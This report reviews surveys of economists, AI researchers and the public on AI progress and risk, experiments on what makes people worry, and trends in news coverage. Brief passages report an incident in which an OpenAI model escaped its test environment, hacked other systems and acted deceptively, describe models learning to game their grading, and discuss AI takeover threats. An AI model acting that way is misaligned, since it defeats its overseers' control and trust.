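The survey described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of freelance programming jobs that take a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Yet the median forecast for annual economic growth was only 2.5%, compared with about 2% in typical medium-run forecasts from government agencies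 and private forecasters.

Even in the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of just 3.5% by 2050. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55%, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. These would be large changes, but the United States has seen similar levels before. For example, labour force participation was similarly low before most women had paid jobs.

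Karger and colleagues then found that most of the experts' disagreement came from different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about AI's pace.

As a simplified example, suppose an economist expects growth of 2% without rapid AI progress and 4% with it. If she raises her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, her growth forecast rises from 2.4% to 2.8%. A colleague who also starts at 20%, but expects growth of 10% with rapid progress, would forecast 3.6%. His forecast is 1.2 percentage points above her original one, even though they gave rapid progress the same probability, while doubling her probability raised her forecast by only 0.4 points.

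The economists also wanted less dramatic policies than the public did. Among the economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. The public supported all three.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Karger and colleagues cite as the most sceptical voice on productivity, calculated in 2024 that realistic adoption of AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. He argued that most of the tasks AI can affect are low in value or hard to automate reliably. Even with such small gains, he thinks workers' share of income is likely to fall.

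### Disagreement among AI researchers

In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. The question was about only one route to AGI, so the result doesn't show that most researchers think AGI is far away, though it is often read that way. A researcher might expect AGI soon from a new method, or from current methods combined with something else. The survey also came before the large advances of 2026, so it may not reflect what researchers think now.

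The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is older still. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047.

Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of such machines, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Many researchers are therefore not simply hopeful or fearful.

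Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and 38% put it at 10% or more. The median answers to three more direct questions about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power were 5% or 10%. These are high estimates for researchers to give about their own field. Yet 55% of those asked a separate question said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers can take extinction seriously and still think that most of the public debate about it is confused.

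The researchers surveyed also disagreed about whether slower progress would be better. When asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one.

The forecasts depend heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines doing every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so at least one of these dates must be wrong.

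Katja Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). The 2023 results still appear to be the latest published, and they describe researchers' views before almost all of the progress covered in the previous section.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a more recent study, found much greater alarm. It surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if the world carried on as usual. With practical safety measures, the number of risks above 10% fell to five.

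These estimates are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. If 18 separate risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

The risks are surely not independent, and some of them, such as inequality and environmental harm, could cause $100 billion in losses gradually, without any single event. That probably explains part of the gap. But the two studies recruited different experts, which may matter as much as the wording.

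### The most worried researchers

In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a meeting on existential risk answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The forecasters whose 2025 predictions Epoch AI scored in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* had similar views.

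| Group | Median or combined date for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI authors, 2023 | 2047 | 38% of them gave at least 10% |
| Epoch AI's forecasters, around the start of 2025 | 2030 | About 75% of them gave more than 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 2033 | Median estimate of 25% |

The definitions vary, but here the groups that expected human-level AI sooner were also more worried. LEAP found the opposite when it compared experts with the public. Selection is a likely reason. As titotal noted in a comment on the February survey, people who think AGI is far away are less likely to see AI safety as urgent, and so less likely to become leaders in it. Another commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas. An organiser accepted this as fair for an event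 about existential risk.

#### Their response to the slowdown

The slowdown that many people perceived in 2025 was a natural test of whether these researchers' worry depended on rapid progress. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces an *MIT Technology Review* article from that December, for which a journalist interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety. Most said they expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. But the interviewees, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Helen Toner, generally still thought AGI was possible and extremely dangerous.

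They gave different reasons for not being reassured. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that even if AGI were 30 years away, many people should be working on the problem now. She also pointed out that most forecasts had shortened from many decades to between a few years and 20 years, and that a small delay did little to change that.

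Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, was more concerned that policy was getting worse. His own forecast was less definite than that title suggests. According to another comment on the February survey, in January 2026 he gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thought the biggest recent change was that people who are hard to dismiss had begun to call AI dangerous.

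Two members of the Trump administration drew the opposite lesson from the same events. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the administration's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another technology investor advising the White House, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". Both statements were mainly about timing, and one disappointing product launch was weak evidence even about timing.

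#### November 2026

Eleven months later, the most prominent warnings were about the next few years. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that neither ordinary people nor the American president could stop them.

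Constantin (2026) reported that Christiano, an OpenAI board member, put the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10%. If the risk stayed at 10% in each of three years, the total risk would be about 27% (1 − 0.9³), although Christiano may expect it to change from year to year. Field (2026) reported that Christiano worries about how companies train AI. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and he thinks they are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

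Other specialists gave high estimates that autumn, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%, without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

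We can't average or rank these numbers because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. A takeover is also different from extinction. In the comments on the February survey, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought a takeover would lead to literal extinction about 25% of the time. Together, these figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction.

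These are the views of a few people, and journalists quote them partly because they are alarming. LEAP's much broader panel gave far lower estimates in the spring, although its question was about a different kind of catastrophe and came before most of the year's incidents.

### Do forecasts and worry move together?

LEAP's experts do think that faster progress would be more dangerous. In the ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Each panelist answered for slow and for rapid progress by 2030. The median expert gave these estimates:

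| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists explained this by saying that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Even with a fivefold increase in risk between the scenarios, a change in someone's forecast of AI progress has only a small effect on her overall estimate of risk. Suppose someone with these median views comes to expect much faster progress and moves 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 rises by only 1.6 points (0.2 × 8).

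Someone who came to expect faster AI progress could reasonably become more hopeful as well as more afraid. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the tenth wave, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. The median expert also expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million with slow progress. Experts did not expect people to feel much more satisfied with their lives in either case.

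In the survey of safety leaders, respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.25), so differences in expected AGI dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so there may be no link. Nearly everyone in this group expected AGI fairly soon, which makes a correlation harder to detect, so the link could also be stronger among researchers in general.

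When these leaders expected AGI did seem to affect how they wanted to spend money. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

Expectations of faster AI progress have sometimes grown while worry has fallen. Between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, a drop of more than twice the margin of error. The surveys drew on similar pools of researchers but not the same individuals, so we can't be sure that any one researcher came to expect faster progress and worry less.

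The December 2025 interviews did compare the same people's views over time, though they had to recall their earlier views. Most now expected very capable AI to arrive later than they once had, but were about as worried as before. We would expect this if their worry depends mainly on whether anyone can control very capable AI, and only a little on when it arrives. But the interviewees were committed campaigners and researchers with public positions to defend, so they may have been less likely than other people to say they had become less worried.

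LEAP is much better placed to answer the question, but it hasn't yet published the necessary data. It found that, between 2025 and 2026, the same experts came to expect a larger impact from AI, but it asked about catastrophe only in 2026. If the institute repeats the questions from its ninth wave, it can check whether the panelists who raised their forecasts of AI progress the most also became the most worried.

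## Experiments: what makes people more or less worried

Reading about AI's dangers makes people somewhat more worried, but reading that AI will arrive sooner doesn't seem to add much worry. In the most direct test, people who read that AI would replace workers within two years were not significantly more worried than people who read that it would take decades. Vivid incidents may persuade people better than forecasts do, though the evidence for that is much weaker.

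### What random assignment adds

Polls can link knowledge of AI to worry but can't show which causes which. In a randomised survey experiment, researchers address this by randomly choosing who reads a text. The groups should then be alike, on average, in age, politics, temperament and even traits nobody measured. If the people who read the text give more worried answers than those who didn't, by more than sampling error can explain, the text is the likely cause.

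It is harder to know how large such an effect would be outside the survey. Researchers pay participants to read something that many of them would normally skip, and usually question them a few minutes later, before they have heard anyone disagree with it. Some participants also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. All of this could make the effect larger than it would be in ordinary life. But a real event can stay in the news and come up in conversation for weeks, so it might change opinion far more than one short text does.

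### Forecasts of when AI will take jobs

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults for a study in *The Journal of Politics* and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in AI and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The forecast date for this "transformative AI" was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast.

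Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, and rated their worry about job loss. They also gave their views on policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining. Menon and Zhang were testing whether nearer dangers feel more pressing, an idea from construal level theory, a psychological account of how distance in time affects judgement. If so, the 2026 forecast should have caused the most worry.

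According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts that AI would take jobs sooner generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of three policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the group that read none, but no change in policy preferences.

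UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that participants who read about rapid AI development expected automation to come only slightly sooner. Of the three forecasts, only the one for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that this worry was about losing jobs within the next decade, even though 2060 falls well outside it. Menon and Zhang suspect that people found the imminent forecast less believable. Readers may dismiss a text that says AI will replace nurses in two years, but accept one that says it will happen by 2060 and start to wonder about the years in between.

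This explanation is plausible, but Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found each forecast. The result could also be due to chance. Even if none of the three forecasts had any effect, there would be about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold for significance, treating the comparisons as independent. We can't conclude that two forecasts differ in their effects just because one passes that threshold and the other doesn't.

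The experiment could also have missed small effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. For a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 5.6 percentage points. Combining the three forecast groups reduces the margin to about 4.6 points, which may be why an effect appeared in that comparison. The results are good evidence that a shorter timeline does not cause a large rise in worry, but they do not rule out a small effect.

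The headlines on both news items overstate the findings. Menon and Zhang measured how much a forecast changed people's worry, so their results don't show that people were unworried to begin with.

The survey also took place 17 months before GPT-5 and more than two years before the incidents of summer 2026. If people dismissed the shortest forecast because it seemed unbelievable, they might well react differently now that AI systems can do much more.

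### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction distract individual readers from the harm AI already does, as critics of these warnings often say. They ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants from an online panel. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

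Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effects of the headlines about existential risk, compared with no headlines.

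| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Significant after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
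| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests at a 5% threshold, we would expect about three false positives even if the headlines had no effect.

A rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale is equivalent to a quarter of participants moving up one point and the rest not moving. That is a modest change, but not a trivial one for five headlines. Reading about catastrophe does not seem to have crowded out concern about present harms. Only one rating of a present harm fell noticeably, in the second experiment, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce that fall. In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe also became more inclined to think that AI could cause present harms.

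Hoes and Gilardi describe these results as concern, but participants rated what AI might do, not how uneasy they felt. A reader could come to believe that AI is capable of a catastrophe and feel no more uneasy. It still seems unlikely that worry about present harms fell sharply while people continued to think those harms were just as likely and serious.

In every group, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present problems. The qualifier is warranted because the experiments tested only how individual readers' thinking changed.

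A participant can give both kinds of harm a higher rating, but institutions have to divide limited money and time between them. A foundation that spends more on preventing catastrophes has less for everything else, and a legislative committee with time for one hearing has to choose its subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as questions that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open. Warnings about extinction could divert officials and funders from bias even if no member of the public became less worried about it.

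### Longer texts

Reading several pages about AI's dangers can change people's opinions of AI without changing their expectations of what it will be able to do. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues questioned 97 Americans before and after they read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026).

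Afterwards, participants viewed AI's impact on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues found very strong evidence for both changes using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypothesis of a change with how well they fit the hypothesis of no change. For views of AI's impact, the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. This doesn't mean that the change itself was large.

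But the evidence favoured little or no change on a combined measure of whether people thought AI would replace human work. This measure included questions about whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. If worry depended mainly on expecting AI to be highly capable, we might have expected worry and these answers to change together.

This evidence has limitations. The combined measure reflects more than expected ability, because it also included whether people would *prefer* an AI doctor or teacher. Results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive, which is surprising after such a packet, although Hou and colleagues asked different questions about this before and after. They also analysed the Doomsday group's changes without comparing them with a control group.

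The other 718 participants read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. They were randomly assigned versions with or without human-like wording, such as saying that nobody understands how models "think". The wording made little difference to their views, at least within a single session.

#### Political speeches

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Participants read either an invented political statement about automation and AI or no statement. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The balanced version combined the two.

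Of those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The statements changed the answers by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses in their reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |

Menon and Zhang found no effect on policy preferences, but the two results may not conflict. Battiston and colleagues had enough participants to detect effects of under three points, about half the size of the smallest effect Menon and Zhang could reliably have detected on a yes-or-no question. Battiston and colleagues also asked whether politicians should do anything at all, which is easier to agree with than a particular policy. Their statements included a promise of action, so some readers may have responded to the promise rather than the prediction.

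To test whether people would act on their opinions, Battiston and colleagues also offered them real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. Reading a statement that wasn't pessimistic lowered the share who said they would sign by about three percentage points. The balanced statement had this effect even though it made people more likely to want government action.

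#### Information that reduces worry

Reading about AI and jobs can make people less worried. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave some participants in the United States and Germany scientific information about the likely effects of automation on the labour market, and this reduced their concerns. The first version of their paper dates from July 2022, before ChatGPT, so the same information might be less reassuring today.

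They also found that the information had opposite effects on the demand for policy, depending on what people already believed about the future of work. Experiments that report only averages can hide such differences. If a text raises support for a basic income by five points in half the population and lowers it by five in the other half, the average effect is zero, though the text has changed many people's answers. A similar pattern could explain Menon and Zhang's results on policy.

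### Messages meant to mobilise people

Campaigners want to know which warnings would get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

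Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their method can't establish that because it only ranks messages against each other. A person alarmed by all 18 messages could give the same answers as a person bored by all of them. Hoes and Gilardi's participants responded to headlines about catastrophe, so such messages can have an effect even if people find others more compelling.

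Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can also lower the whole theme's score. A message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the score for mental health. The ranking varied with age, and existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The authors are campaigners who want the public to demand AI regulation, so they have good reason to find out which messages work. But they wrote the messages they tested, and they had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in an earlier survey, so they may have written better messages for those themes. Their focus groups also suggest that the winning theme has a weakness. People cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

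#### A lecture at Harvard

A longer and more personal argument might have more effect than a one-line message. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience.

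Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. Newcomers to the subject moved the most:

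| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience was far from typical. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%, less than a third of this audience's estimate before the talk. People who attend an evening talk on a subject usually already care about it. The comparison also leaves out about half of the 180 or so attendees, which would include anyone who left early because the argument annoyed them.

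There was also no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour thinking about the question, or because they felt they were supposed to. The speaker was also one of the two people who wrote up the results. The difference between newcomers and experts is more informative than the overall rise, because it is less obvious why social pressure would affect only newcomers. But the expert row includes only ten people, and only two of them changed their answer.

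#### A real incident

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the messaging firm Engagious, describes focus groups of conservatives and liberals who used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script about AI risk. In the first round, in late July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

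In the second round, in August, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made catastrophic risks seem plausible.

This wasn't strictly an experiment, because Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. The groups were also small, and Engagious gives no figure for the effect. The second script had other changes that could have helped. For instance, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. Still, the result fits Menon and Zhang's suggestion that people discount warnings they find hard to believe, since an incident that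 has already happened is harder to dismiss than an executive's prediction.

Participants in the first round supported all six policies that Engagious presented, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures like these than to "more regulation" in general.

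### Does information about speed change worry?

Menon and Zhang's experiment is the best evidence on whether beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect worry, and it suggests that they have little or no effect. But the forecasts used in the experiment barely changed those beliefs. If expecting automation one year sooner makes people one percentage point more likely to worry, a forecast that brings their expected date forward by a year on average will raise worry by only one point, which the experiment could not have detected. A larger change in belief might still matter, and a person who became convinced that her job would disappear in two years might be terrified.

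Telling people a date seems to be a poor way to change how worried they are. Whether the information is about them probably matters more. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers the probability of job loss for their own occupation, and this changed the levels of taxation and government handouts the workers preferred. In a 2025 experiment described by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

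These workers learned about what AI could do to their jobs, not about how fast AI in general was improving. Both experiments also measured policy preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about worry. But they suggest that a demonstration of AI's abilities can influence opinion when people can see what it means for them, which most people can't see from a higher score on a mathematics benchmark.

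None of these experiments tested the effect of telling people that AI progress was slowing, so we don't know whether the reports of a slowdown in 2025 reassured anyone who believed them. Such news might relieve someone who fears for her job, but not someone who already worries that AI is unreliable.

Two newer trials may help. One is *Anticipating AI* (Fossett et al., 2026), a registered experiment on how beliefs about technological progress affect people's decisions about what to learn. It was due to finish in September 2026, but the public registration gives no results and withholds the design to keep it from participants. Judging by its title, the experiment seems to deal directly with beliefs about progress, though perhaps not with worry.

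Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show each of 1,500 people a video about technology replacing workers, a video about technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated one. For a random half of participants, the questions would begin with "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…". That could show whether a reminder of AI's progress is enough to change people's expectations about jobs, but not what happens when people come to believe that progress is faster or slower than they had thought. To test that, researchers would need to give randomly chosen groups credible evidence of fast or slow progress, check that their beliefs about speed had changed, and ask about worry again some weeks later.

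## News coverage: how attention to AI risk has risen and fallen since the 1980s

Newspaper coverage of AI fell in the late 1980s, rose again around 2009, and grew sharply after the launch of ChatGPT. The share of coverage about AI's dangers also grew, so readers saw many more warnings. Progress in AI, product launches, and famous people's warnings probably each explain part of the change, but the available studies can't cleanly separate these causes.

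### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied how *The New York Times* covered AI between January 1986 and mid-2016. From more than three million articles, they took every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", over 8,000 in all. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its optimism or pessimism on five-point scales, and marked any specific hope or concern it expressed, such as better healthcare or losing control of AI.

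The share of the newspaper's articles that discussed AI fell from 1987 to its lowest point in 1995, then rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years. Yet the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level. Worry about jobs also rose sharply, while hope that AI would make work easier became less common.

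Worry about AI can grow in news coverage that remains mostly optimistic. If the share of AI articles that mention loss of control rises from two in 100 in one decade to six in 100 in a later one, it has tripled, but 94 in 100 still don't mention it.

The counts behind this trend are small. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years, fewer than eight a year on average. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, 81% of the marked paragraphs did express the concern. Requiring two votes would have removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. The one-vote rule was reasonable for such rare concerns, but a few mistaken votes could noticeably change the figure for a single year.

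Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in loss-of-control worries in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, so one newspaper's editorial choices don't fully explain the trend. The posts are weaker evidence about public opinion, because Reddit users often discuss what they have read in the news.

### AI winters and revivals

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall after disappointing results. The first came in the 1970s, when the British and American governments cut research funding. Newspaper coverage provides little evidence about that winter. Fast and Horvitz found only 40 *Times* abstracts from 1956 to 1986 that mentioned AI, the earliest from 1977.

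The second AI winter began in 1987. Businesses had bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, and many did less than their makers had promised. The market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed. Complaints in the *Times* about AI's lack of progress peaked in 1988, and the newspaper then wrote less and less about AI. In this period, coverage does seem to have followed AI's results and the money spent on it.

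The revival in coverage is harder to explain by progress alone. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but coverage didn't rise sharply until 2009. That was still three years before a neural network's success at recognising images persuaded many researchers that the method worked. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, but note that the rise followed both a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers had discussed the long-term effects of their work. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, so he may have been especially inclined to notice its influence.

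Fame seems to have helped later warnings get coverage too. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 article that presented the dangers of machines without morality as worries of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Progress in AI may have prompted these worries, but newspapers probably reported them because both men were famous.

A milder disappointment came just before ChatGPT. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles about AI in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The number rose from 2016, peaked in 2019, fell, then surged in 2023. They also closely read 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022. More of these emphasised AI's benefits (46%) than its drawbacks (37%), but complaints that AI had fallen short of its promise were more common than hype. Over half the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and only five mentioned massive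 job losses.

Some of these articles presented slow progress as good news because it preserved jobs, as we would expect if worry about jobs depends on progress. But OpenAI released ChatGPT only five months after the period ended, so a year of articles about disappointing progress was a poor predictor of later progress.

### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites and extracted the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

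Their method, frame semantics, treats a sentence as describing one or more standard situations, or "frames", each with its own roles. For example, "Scientists warned ministers about AI" contains a warning frame, in which scientists are the speakers, ministers are the audience and AI is the topic. Software labelled the frames in every sentence, so the researchers could count warnings directly. Counting positive and negative words would have shown only the general tone.

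Two of the researchers' measures needed human judgement, so two people each read 200 sentences about danger from before the launch and 200 from after it. The ranges in the table show where the two readers differed.

| Measure | Before launch | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences in which AI was the source of the danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
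| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |
| Articles that mentioned AGI | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |

Warnings tripled as a share of all frames after the launch. Ryazanov and colleagues also noticed more references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" that didn't explain what these were. Readers can take such phrases to mean that AI is too powerful or that it makes too many mistakes, so this coverage could raise worry without convincing anyone that AI is advancing quickly.

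Most of the increase in articles with danger-related language came from the sites publishing more about AI overall. They published about 50 such articles a month before the launch (132 × 0.377) and about 377 after it (842 × 0.448), a rise of more than sevenfold. If the share of AI articles with such language had stayed the same, the number would still have risen more than sixfold. (The study's abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but its monthly figures don't support this.) The number of articles mentioning AGI rose from 15 to 100, even though AGI's share of coverage did not change.

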